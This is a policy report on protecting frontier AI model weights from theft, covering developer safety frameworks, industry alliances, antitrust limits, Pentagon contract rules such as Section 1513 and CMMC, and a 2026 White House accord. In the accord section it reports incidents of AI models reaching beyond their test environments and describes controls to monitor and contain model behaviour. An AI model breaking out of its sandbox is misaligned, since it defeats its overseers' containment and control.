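Anthropic's ASL-3 sounds like RAND's SL3 but is weaker against insiders. On 14 May 2025, about a week before releasing its first model under the standard, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state from the threats the standard covers. Until then it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the danger at this level came from many people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the model's safeguards than from theft. It added that few employees could steal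 a model. The argument is reasonable when the danger is amateurs making weapons. But Anthropic narrowed its promise just before it took effect, and no rival or regulator had a say.

OpenAI has provided the best test so far of whether a developer will keep a promise that sets it back while its rivals are free to carry on. In early August 2026, it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It slowed Astra's development, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also begun to isolate its testing environments, restrict network access and strengthen the encryption of model weights. Constantin adds that OpenAI paused about two weeks of one type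 of training and put its largest run on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level.

So a developer did accept the disadvantage of moving first, which the two-firm game predicts it would not. But the Hugging Face break-in had just embarrassed OpenAI, which might otherwise have been less willing to slow down. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether it did everything it had promised. The framework called for a halt until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard. In late September the company wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices.

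OpenAI also reserves the right to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It also promises to remain more protective than the other developer. That would slow a race to the bottom but not prevent one, because if several developers had the same clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer.

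In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks for the non-profit SaferAI. They adapted 65 weighted criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each company on each criterion, with supporting quotations and reasons. Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%.

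Measures against model theft fall under the category called risk treatment, together with safeguards against misuse and evidence that a model is safe. The median score in that category was 21%. A company that copied the best commitment any competitor had made on each criterion would have scored 54%, both on risk treatment and overall. Other developers have therefore already promised much of what a typical framework lacks.

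The study graded documents, so a company with excellent security and a vague policy would score badly. The graders also checked only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. The study is more useful for judging whether rivals could hold a developer to its word, and its findings on that are discouraging. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause, and that several measure their own risk against that of competitors. The study also predates the most important revision of a framework so far.

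### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic justified that revision with an argument much like the two-firm game. It reasoned that the overall risk depends on every developer, so if one paused to build protections while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development. It therefore separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

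SL4 moved to the second group. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 security for models that could replace the world's leading specialists in designing new biological weapons, and for models that automate research. It no longer commits to reaching that level unilaterally, and it dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Williams and Freund stress that the company did not lower any existing protection. Anthropic also added regular risk reports and a public roadmap of security goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments.

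The old policy was less firm than many people believed, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

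Three commitments now depend explicitly on competitors. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, those that pass the threshold for automated research.

- If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
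- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protection, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The second commitment resembles the conditional promise in the game, except that Anthropic promises to act once its competitors have acted. If every developer copied that wording, they could all wait for one another indefinitely without breaking their word. A promise to adopt SL4 by a fixed date, provided the others sign up to the same date, would avoid this problem. The first commitment partly solves it, because a clear leader would go first, but the leading companies have seldom been far apart.

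Timing is another difficulty. A developer can match a rival's new filter for dangerous questions fairly quickly. But Gekker and colleagues estimate that reaching SL4 takes two to three years, so a company that starts only after its rivals have finished would be exposed for most of that time.

Anthropic thinks outside bodies that oversee all frontier developers would probably be the best way to put its recommendations into effect. Its SL4 recommendation could be less strict under a credible common regime, because developers would no longer have to treat one another as likely thieves. Williams and Freund reply that, by this logic, the company should campaign harder for regulation. They also suggest promises it could afford to make alone, such as minimum staffing or investment for its roadmap goals.

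They mildly favour the change overall. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest policy to a commitment that the company would not keep. The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had passed a threshold, since admitting it would trigger expensive measures. But the change looks worse for security than for safety in general. Risk reports can inform the public about a weakness, but they don't prevent theft, and the measures that Anthropic made conditional are the ones meant to defend against states.

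### The joint bodies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes guidance on security practices. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked this kind of sharing, between companies and with government, second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness among all their priorities for AI security.

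The two-firm game mostly doesn't apply to sharing warnings. A developer that tells its rivals about a new method of attack loses little and can expect useful warnings in return. Persuading a company to report its own break-ins is harder, because the reports could embarrass it or help a competitor win its customers. The Forum cannot inspect or fine its members, and it has not set a minimum level of security for them.

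OpenAI and Anthropic were also among the founders of the Coalition for Secure AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024). More than a dozen technology firms set it up under OASIS, a non-profit that oversees open-source projects, to make AI applications more secure, which is a different task from protecting a developer's weights from a foreign state.

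The newest body is the Open Secure AI Alliance, which the chip designer Nvidia launched on 27 July 2026. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists about 120 inaugural partners, including Microsoft, Amazon, SpaceXAI, Mistral, Cohere, IBM, Palantir and many security firms, but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Of those four, all but Anthropic had signed a related industry letter supporting open-weight models, as Axios reported in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

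The partners intend to develop and share open tools for finding software flaws, verifying the identity of AI agents and defending computer systems. Nvidia's announcement includes no security level for members to meet, no inspections and no penalties. Nvidia also asks governments to treat open models as defensive assets, and SpaceXAI plans to release the weights of its Grok models. The alliance may do a lot for the security of ordinary software, but it is unlikely to set a rule on how well developers must guard their weights.

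### What hosts and customers can demand

A business customer can use its contract to ask a developer for a SOC 2 report (an accountant's report on the developer's controls), prompt notice of breaches, limits on data retention and a right to audit. Big buyers sometimes press harder. In April 2025, Patrick Opet, head of information security at JPMorgan Chase, published an open letter urging the bank's software suppliers to put security ahead of releasing new features quickly.

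Customers mostly want protection for their own data, and developers have responded, as Anthropic did by offering zero data retention. If a foreign intelligence service quietly copies a model's weights, a bank that uses the model still has its service, and its records are still safe. The bank therefore has little reason to pay more for a model whose weights are better guarded.

Companies that rent out computing power are better placed to enforce a standard. A cloud host controls the building and much of the hardware, and could refuse to store a frontier model unless the developer met a given security level. But the largest hosts profit from their tenants' growth. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. A strict host could also lose a tenant worth billions of dollars to a more lenient one, so the hosts are in a two-firm game of their own. Google and SpaceX run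 their own data centres, so no outside host could impose terms on much of their work.

### How the card networks did it

Firms can impose security on a whole industry by contract, as the payment card companies did. In 2004 Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB combined their separate programmes into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Its 12 main requirements include restricting access to card data, encrypting it when it crosses public networks and testing systems regularly.

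A chain of contracts binds merchants to the standard. A network such as Visa requires the banks that process merchants' card payments to follow its rules, and each bank writes those rules into its contracts with merchants. A merchant with more than six million transactions a year on one network generally needs an annual on-site assessment, while most small merchants fill in a questionnaire. If a merchant falls short, the network fines the bank, and the bank passes the fine on to the merchant. As a last resort, the merchant can be barred from taking cards.

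Trade sources commonly put the fines at $5,000 to $100,000 a month. A breach can cost far more. After hackers broke into the retailer Genesco in 2010, Visa collected about $13.3 million from Genesco's banks, which recovered the money from Genesco. The retailer sued Visa in 2013 to get it back, arguing that the charges were unlawful penalties.

Rewards and fines did change behaviour. In December 2006 Visa set aside $20 million to reward banks whose large merchants complied, and threatened to fine banks up to $25,000 a month for each large merchant that did not. Visa reported that more than three quarters of the largest US merchants had complied by the end of 2007. Compliance was harder to sustain. Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard, reported in its *Payment Security Report* (2020) that 27.9% of organisations still met every requirement at an interim check in 2019, down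 from 55.4% in 2016.

It is less clear how many breaches the standard has prevented. In 2017 Verizon reported that none of the organisations whose card breaches it had investigated was fully compliant when the breach occurred. This is weak evidence that compliance prevents breaches, because investigators who arrive after a break-in are looking for a failure and will usually find one. Some companies had also passed assessments shortly before they were breached. Target, a retailer, was certified in September 2013, about two months before thieves began stealing data on some 40 million cards from its systems. Heartland, a payment processor, had also passed before its breach in 2008. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant firms but restored it within about two months, which suggests that even a powerful gatekeeper hesitates to exclude a large customer for long.

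The card networks have advantages that nobody in AI has. Few shops can survive without accepting Visa and Mastercard, but a frontier developer can choose among several hosts or build its own data centre. The networks and their banks also suffer directly from card fraud, so they want the rules to work. And they can detect a breach that the shop itself has missed, because when many stolen cards were previously used at the same shop, the banks can identify it as the likely source. Stolen weights leave no comparable trail, so the chance of detection in the penalty formula would be much lower.

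The penalties would also have to be much larger. In the earlier example, a developer saves $13.7 billion by stopping at the level of security that suits it, so a fine of $100,000 a month would not change its decision. Only the threat of losing something essential, such as access to chips, would do that.

Nvidia probably comes closest to being a gatekeeper, since most frontier developers buy its chips. It could require a minimum level of security from its largest buyers. But Google and Amazon design their own chips, and Nvidia would be risking sales to prevent losses that mostly fall on others. Nvidia also campaigns publicly for open weights, which makes it unlikely to enforce secrecy.

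### How far antitrust law allows cooperation

Any standard that developers enforced on one another would have to comply with US antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a joint technical standard against its harm to competition. They are much more hostile to agreements that limit output or keep prices up. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding and rejected the argument that price competition would endanger public safety. Developers that agreed to delay their models for safety reasons could expect courts to reject that justification too.

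On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development ("Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown", Associated Press, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

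The subscribers are complaining about a slowdown, not shared security rules. A rule requiring every company to encrypt its weights would be much easier to defend. Strict security falls between the two cases, because SL4 or SL5 would slow research at every company that adopted it. A standard could also hurt smaller competitors if the largest developers wrote it to require measures that only they could afford. The danger is smaller if an independent body writes the standard and members can exceed it and choose their own prices and release dates.

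Sharing information about attacks carries the least legal risk. The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Congress added an explicit antitrust exemption for them in 2015. That law lapsed briefly in late 2025, and Congress then renewed it for a short period.

Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question for "AI & Antitrust" (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance may well be enough for a security standard. Regulators could explain that developers may agree on minimum controls and independent inspections, but not on when to release a model. A broad exemption would protect useful security talks but might also shelter deals largely unrelated to security.

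Legal clarity would make it safer for companies to cooperate, but it wouldn't require them to. OpenAI appears to accept that companies can't hold one another to a standard without government help. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it calls for developers to act collectively and for governments to change developers' incentives. It also asks governments to require frontier developers to secure the systems they control.

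## What can governments demand as customers?

Governments can require better security without regulating the whole industry by writing it into their contracts to buy AI. Congress has ordered the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War by the current administration) to do this. Under the statute, the department draws up a security framework, which officials then turn into a clause of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the rulebook for military contracts. A company that signs a contract containing the clause promises to meet the framework. If it fails to, the department can end the contract and give future work to someone else. If the company lied about its security, the government can also sue it for fraud.

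AI companies don't have to sell to the Pentagon, so putting security terms in its contracts avoids an argument over whether the government may regulate them. But companies that dislike the terms can refuse them.

### What Section 1513 requires

Congress enacted Section 1513 on 18 December 2025 as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets military policy. The section, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), covers any AI system that the Defense Department acquires and everything that goes into developing and deploying it: source code, model weights, training data, evaluation software and the details of training methods. It applies to every company with an agreement to develop, deploy, store or host such a system, including cloud hosts as well as developers.

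The framework must address counterfeit parts and poisoned data in the supply chain, deliberate tampering, and the theft or accidental exposure of systems and data. It must also cover staff training, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. The section also lists insider threats, but only those from the department's own workforce. This omission is odd because the people best placed to copy a model's weights work for the developer. Officials could add contractors' staff, since the list is not exhaustive, but Congress did not expressly tell them to.

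Protection must be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering would do. The department must prioritize the most capable AI systems, and its strictest tier must offer protection similar to that of "national security systems". This is the legal term for government computers used for purposes such as intelligence work, military command and handling classified information. That level of protection is probably well above what developers have now. Without a mapping between RAND's scale and the rules for classified systems, it is unclear whether a developer in the top tier would need SL4, SL5 or something in between.

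Other parts of the section give the department reasons to ask for less. It must tailor the rules narrowly to each company's technology and task, and weigh their benefits against their costs, including slower AI development. It must at least consider national security and the country's technological lead, which a company leaves out when it decides for itself how much security to buy. But the section doesn't specify how much weight to give a month of delay, so an official who values speed highly enough could satisfy it with weak rules.

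When writing the rules, the department should draw on existing documents from NIST, the US standards agency, and extend its current schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks contractors' cybersecurity. It must then amend the DFARS "or take other similar action" to make the rules binding on contractors.

The only deadline is 16 June 2026, for a progress update to Congress. Neither the framework nor the contract clause has a due date, as Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) points out. The department sets its own timetable in an implementation plan, which must also identify how to fund the work.

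Congress was stricter about the department's own systems. Section 1512, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a security policy for the AI it uses. The policy must cover threats such as model tampering, data leaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. A report on how well the department's practices work was due by 31 August 2026.

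### What the Pentagon had produced by December 2026

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a framework under Section 1513. In July 2026, *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) still described the framework as forthcoming. The June update was for congressional committees, and the section does not require the department to make it public, so work may be further along than is publicly known.

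Basumallik and colleagues doubt that officials will favour security when they weigh the costs. They cite a January 2026 strategy memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". In June a presidential memorandum gave the department 120 days to revise its purchasing so that it could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. Neither document rules out strict security, but officials can infer from both that their superiors care more about speed.

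Another provision, Section 1533, may affect suppliers sooner. It requires the Pentagon to complete a standard method for assessing the AI models it uses, including their security, by June 2027, and to assess its major systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. Basumallik and colleagues note that this threshold could exclude powerful models that only a few specialists use.

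The next defence act, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, was still a bill on 8 December (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Basumallik and colleagues list AI provisions in the earlier House and Senate drafts that cover reporting AI incidents within the department, using AI agents and promoting competition among suppliers. None of these revises Section 1513. The final act might, but until it becomes law the section stands as Congress passed it.

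*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent 2026) describes a more specific bill, proposed by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand. Companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more would have to tell the department how they protect their models and who has access to the weights, certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate, and report any theft of weights within 72 hours. The bill's security guidance would be voluntary, so a company could comply and remain at SL3. Still, the Pentagon would learn things about developers' security that outsiders now have to guess.

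### How the method worked for other contractors

The Pentagon has been trying for years to enforce security by contract, and the results are a warning for Section 1513. Since 2017, contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information have had to follow NIST SP 800-171, a list of security controls. For eight years the government mostly relied on their own word that they complied. CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, a think tank analysis, reports that when the department's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors in 2022, all ten were in violation. If half of all contractors had complied, ten picked at random would all have failed only about once in a thousand tries, though these ten may not have been typical and some violations may have been minor.

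CMMC was meant to replace trust with checks. It has three levels, which depend on the information a contractor handles.

| Level | What the contractor handles | Requirements | Original plan for checking | Checking since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public information from a government contract | 15 basic safeguards | Yearly self-assessment | Unchanged |
| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information | The 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171 | For many firms, an outside assessment every three years | Self-assessment every three years, confirmed yearly, and some government checks |
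| 3 | Such information in high-priority programmes that face sophisticated attackers | Further controls from NIST SP 800-172 | Assessment by the government | Suspended |

The scheme took almost six years to go from legislation to contracts. Crowell & Moring trace it to a provision in the defence act for fiscal year 2020. The Pentagon rewrote its first version after complaints about cost and complexity. It proposed the rule for the second version in December 2023 and issued the final rule in October 2024 (Federal Register, 2025). The first requirements entered contracts on 10 November 2025. At the same pace, a clause under Section 1513 would arrive in late 2031.

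Outside assessments were due to begin in November 2026, but on 13 July the Pentagon suspended them, mainly citing the burden on small businesses. The US Small Business Administration estimates that certification can cost a small company about $593,800 with an outside assessment and $388,600 without one, according to the law firm Troutman (2026). If those figures are right, dropping the outside assessment saves only about a third of the cost. CSIS makes a similar point using the Pentagon's own estimate that an initial outside assessment would cost a small company about $102,000, of which only $31,000 would go to the assessor. That estimate excludes the cost of the security controls themselves, because contractors should have had those in place since 2017.

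Contractors' comments suggest the same. *CMMC Pause*, a blog post by Hive Systems, which sells CMMC services, relays an October investigation based on internal Pentagon summaries of 997 responses. Many respondents complained about software licences, specialised systems, paperwork and uncertainty over which information they had to protect, and some also cited the price of assessments. Even so, more than half of those who responded supported the pause, according to remarks by the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, reported in Harper (2026), *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*.

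Davies defended the suspension by saying that "compliance doesn't equal security". She argued that an assessment shows a company's defences on one day, while attackers keep adapting. That is a good argument for continuous monitoring but not for self-assessment, which also shows a single day and is easier to get wrong. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and so has an interest in keeping them employed, replied that the defence industry had already tried self-attestation and that it had failed. The inspector general's findings support that claim.

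Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's task force set out short- and medium-term steps in October. These include possibly restarting outside assessments in a narrower form, but none of the options has been approved yet, according to Hive Systems.

Some of these problems would hardly affect frontier AI. Tens of thousands of defence firms hold sensitive information, but CMMC had 633 certified assessors in late 2025. The Pentagon buys frontier models from a handful of companies, for which $600,000 is trivial. These companies would need fewer but better assessors. Some proposals would use procurement rules to require expert audits.

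The Pentagon's reaction to a conflict between security and supply is more worrying. It chose to suspend outside assessments, which CSIS notes might have forced it to issue many waivers to avoid disrupting purchases. It could face the same choice over AI, with far fewer suppliers to turn to if some failed. It would also be building the AI framework on a scheme that it is still redesigning.

CMMC protects the government's information on a contractor's computers, so it doesn't fill the gap in the meantime. A commercial model's weights probably fall outside the scheme, because they belong to the developer, which trained them for the general market. A developer could meet every CMMC requirement for handling Pentagon documents and still guard its weights badly.

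### What happens to a contractor that lies

A contractor that assesses itself can be tempted to exaggerate. The main deterrent is the US False Claims Act. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for government money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. Reckless disregard for the truth counts as knowledge. A whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and normally keeps 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

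In 2025 the defence contractor MORSE Corp paid $4.6 million to settle one such case. It had reported a score of 104 for its compliance with NIST SP 800-171, on a scale that runs from −203 to 110. A consultant later told the company that its real score was −142, but the company took almost a year to correct the record. The whistleblower received $851,000. Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* explains that a false certification creates liability even if no breach occurs.

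That makes the act unusually well suited to security. Victims of a secret theft can't sue over it, but an employee who knows that the company's paperwork is false can report it immediately. In the earlier penalty formula, whistleblowers raise the chance of detection, which rival developers could do little about. Ramish and Prince (2026), in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*, expect the suspension of outside assessments to increase contractors' legal exposure, because contractors must still affirm that they comply but no longer have an assessor to catch their mistakes first.

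However, the act punishes dishonesty, and a developer can have weak security without lying about it. Anthropic's admission in August 2026 that its defences were insufficient against government-backed hackers would be a poor basis for a fraud claim. The contract also has to be precise. A court can check whether a company requires two people to approve access to the weights, while "appropriate security" leaves room for argument. Since a 2016 Supreme Court ruling, the government has had trouble winning if it knew about a violation and paid anyway. If the Pentagon routinely overlooked weak security to get models quickly, it would therefore weaken its case in court.

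### Civilian agencies and other governments

US civilian agencies already attach security conditions to AI, mainly to protect their own data. Cloud services that hold federal data, including hosted AI models, generally need authorisation under the FedRAMP programme. FedRAMP uses controls from NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue that the SL5 draft also builds on. Its assessment covers the service an agency uses, so it can leave out a developer's separate research cluster. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office bars suppliers from training commercial models on agencies' non-public data without consent. It also directs agencies to avoid depending on one supplier.

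Ramish and Prince describe a broader rule, proposed in June 2026, that would add a newer version of NIST SP 800-171 to the general rules for federal purchasing. Like CMMC, it would protect sensitive government information wherever contractors keep it. Congress ordered model terms for the intelligence agencies' AI contracts, but WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) lists their subjects as data rights, reliance on proprietary information and competition.

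Other governments use the same method but demand less security. Since 2014 Britain has required suppliers to hold a basic certificate, Cyber Essentials, for many central government contracts that involve personal data or IT services, and its defence ministry has a stricter scheme with several levels. Canada began introducing a counterpart to CMMC in 2025. The EU offers public buyers voluntary model clauses for AI contracts, which include cybersecurity. None of these schemes appears to set a level of protection for a frontier model's weights. Even if a foreign buyer demanded more, it would have difficulty checking compliance because the developers' most important operations are in the US.

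### How much the government's business is worth

In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with four frontier AI companies, each worth up to $200 million, as Vincent reports. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to "OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating..." (Fortune, December 2026). Even if the Pentagon spent the full $200 million in one year, that would be 0.4% of OpenAI's revenue. Civilian agencies have paid even less. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered these agencies their chatbots for a nominal $1.

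In the earlier worked example, raising security spending from $4.3 billion, the best level for the company, to $18 billion, the best level for society, would leave the company about $9.4 billion worse off, even after counting the fall in its own risk. A $200 million contract would cover about 2% of that loss, even if all of it were profit.

Small contracts can still have some effect. A company that already spends what is best for it on security loses little by spending slightly more, because each extra dollar still prevents almost a dollar of its own losses. In the example, spending another $1.2 billion would reduce the risk of theft from 6.3% to 5.3% and leave the company only $200 million worse off. Society's expected loss would fall by about $10 billion. A contract clause might therefore be a cheap way to get moderate improvements, if they can be made in small steps. It would do little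 for a project such as an isolated network, which costs billions before it protects anything.

The Pentagon could offer to pay more for better security. Contractors generally pass on whatever costs they can. In Federal News Network's *DoD shepherds CMMC through Trump deregulatory initiative* (2025), a Pentagon official warned that the costs of CMMC, the department's cybersecurity programme for contractors, would show up in the price of its programmes. But a contractor that bills the government for its costs can normally charge it only a fair share of expenses that also benefit other customers. If a developer spent $1 billion on protecting its weights and divided the expense among customers by revenue, a customer that provided 0.4% of its revenue would owe about $4 million. Purchase guarantees could raise the government's share, at the taxpayer's expense.

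Companies also want government business for reasons besides revenue. A military contract can reassure other buyers and give the company a say in policy. Some suppliers have much more at stake than their AI sales. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud programme with a ceiling of $9 billion, and SpaceX, which owns the Grok models, has contracts worth billions to launch military satellites. The Pentagon therefore has more leverage over the big cloud hosts than over OpenAI or Anthropic. That could give the hosts a reason to be strict with their tenants, which they now lack.

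### What the Anthropic dispute showed

In early 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested whether each could do without the other. The dispute was over how the military could use Anthropic's Claude models, not over security. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted permission for every lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly voiced ethical concerns about unchecked government use of AI (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*). In late February the Pentagon set a deadline and threatened to end the contract, invoke emergency powers over industry, or declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would press other military contractors to stop using its products.

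Anthropic did not give in. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, the Pentagon applied the label, and Anthropic went to court. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to use their AI on its classified networks. In October Vincent described the dispute as ongoing and the relationship as "sharply fractured".

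Losing the contract did not cripple Anthropic, which investors later discussed valuing at $965 billion, and the Pentagon found other suppliers within months. The Pentagon might also replace a developer that refused a security clause, and that threat would be stronger if other developers had already accepted the clause. If they all found it too expensive, the Pentagon would have no replacement and would probably change the clause, given its preference for speed.

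The supply-chain label was a much bigger threat than the loss of $200 million, because it could also cost Anthropic sales to other companies. A government that used such a label against a developer with poor security could exert far more pressure than it could through its own purchases. But it would be punishing the developer for conduct outside the contract, which is closer to regulation than to purchasing and raises the legal questions that using purchases was supposed to avoid. After the Anthropic case, developers might also suspect that a security complaint was a pretext for punishing them over some other dispute.

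The outcome also shows how a strict buyer can lose influence. Section 1513 applies only to companies that have an agreement with the department. As long as Anthropic has none, the Pentagon's future security clause will not bind it, even though its models are among those foreign intelligence services would most like to steal.

### Which systems a clause can reach

A government contract may require even a willing supplier to protect only part of what it owns. Suppose a developer installs a model on a classified military network but also keeps the same weights on commercial servers. The network may be very secure, but a thief will target the commercial servers instead. A clause that covers only the government's copy therefore does almost nothing to protect the model.

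Section 1513 seems to account for this problem. It covers the weights and methods behind any system the Pentagon acquires and, on a natural reading, covers them wherever the developer keeps them. But it also requires the rules to be narrowly tailored, so a developer could argue that they should apply only to the government version. Developers can also train a separate version for government customers, or sell the Pentagon an older model and keep their best one out of the contract. If the Pentagon accepts either arrangement, it will pay for good security around less important models.

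Supporters of the section expect its influence to spread. ARI, an advocacy group that campaigned for the section, says in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that it gives suppliers a market incentive to build security in from the start. Crowell & Moring think it may help create industry-wide standards. This is plausible for measures that are easier to apply across a whole company than to run separately for government work, such as staff vetting, login systems and tamper-resistant chips. It is less plausible for measures that slow research or make it hard to serve customers, which a developer would have good reason to confine to a separate government operation.

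Purchasing requirements are hardest to apply to models that a developer never sells. The SL5 draft was written mainly for one such case, a model that works only on its developer's own research. The Pentagon doesn't acquire such a model, so Section 1513 does not cover it, except perhaps for any code or methods it shares with a model the Pentagon has bought.

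## What can the US government obtain without a new law?

A developer can avoid the Pentagon's security terms by not selling to the Pentagon. The president can put pressure on developers in other ways without Congress, and in 2026 the Trump administration tried three. It signed a voluntary accord with six companies, invited developers to let officials test their most capable models before release, and used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market. The accord contains nothing about protecting model weights. Export controls could cover weights directly and carry by far the heaviest penalties, but it is debatable how far the law lets officials use them against an AI model.

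### What the six companies signed

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI) dates from 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the people who signed it with President Trump: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg had the idea at a state dinner the week before and circulated a draft.

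Under the Accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

- Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially where cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats are concerned, and to keep models from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team to check that these controls work and that problems get fixed.
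- An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from all of them and make sure that problems get fixed.

All of this concerns how models behave. The wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* refers to cybersecurity only as an area in which a model might be dangerous. None of the four layers mentions stolen weights, sabotage by outsiders or dishonest employees, so a company could comply fully while keeping its weights on a poorly secured server.

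The Accord may still improve security as a side effect. Mascellino's report links the clause on hacking to incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI reached beyond their test environments. Isolated networks and caps on outgoing data contain a model and also make its weights harder to steal. But a company could instead rely on software that monitors the model for bad behaviour, which would not stop an engineer from copying the weights.

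In July 2023 seven companies voluntarily promised the Biden administration that they would invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased weights. They also promised to limit access to staff who needed it for their jobs and to run a programme for detecting malicious insiders. Nine more companies joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping their promises. The average score for protecting weights was 17%, and 11 companies got zero. Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in public, so some may have done more than they disclosed. The public could not check, because the 2023 promises did not provide for an outside audit of compliance.

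The Accord provides for an auditor but doesn't mention weights. If the signatories added theft and sabotage to the first layer, the other three layers would apply to security too, and the auditor would have to examine security. This amendment would need only the original signatories' agreement.

Microsoft and Amazon signed the 2023 promises but not the Accord, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos both attended the lunch where the others agreed to it. Their missing signatures would matter more if the Accord covered weights, because both companies run data centres that host other developers' models.

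### Deadlines without penalties

The Accord originally had no dates. The administration then set up a task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force adopted its charter in mid-October. On 3 December the White House published a timetable that the task force had agreed with the six companies. The table follows the summary in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

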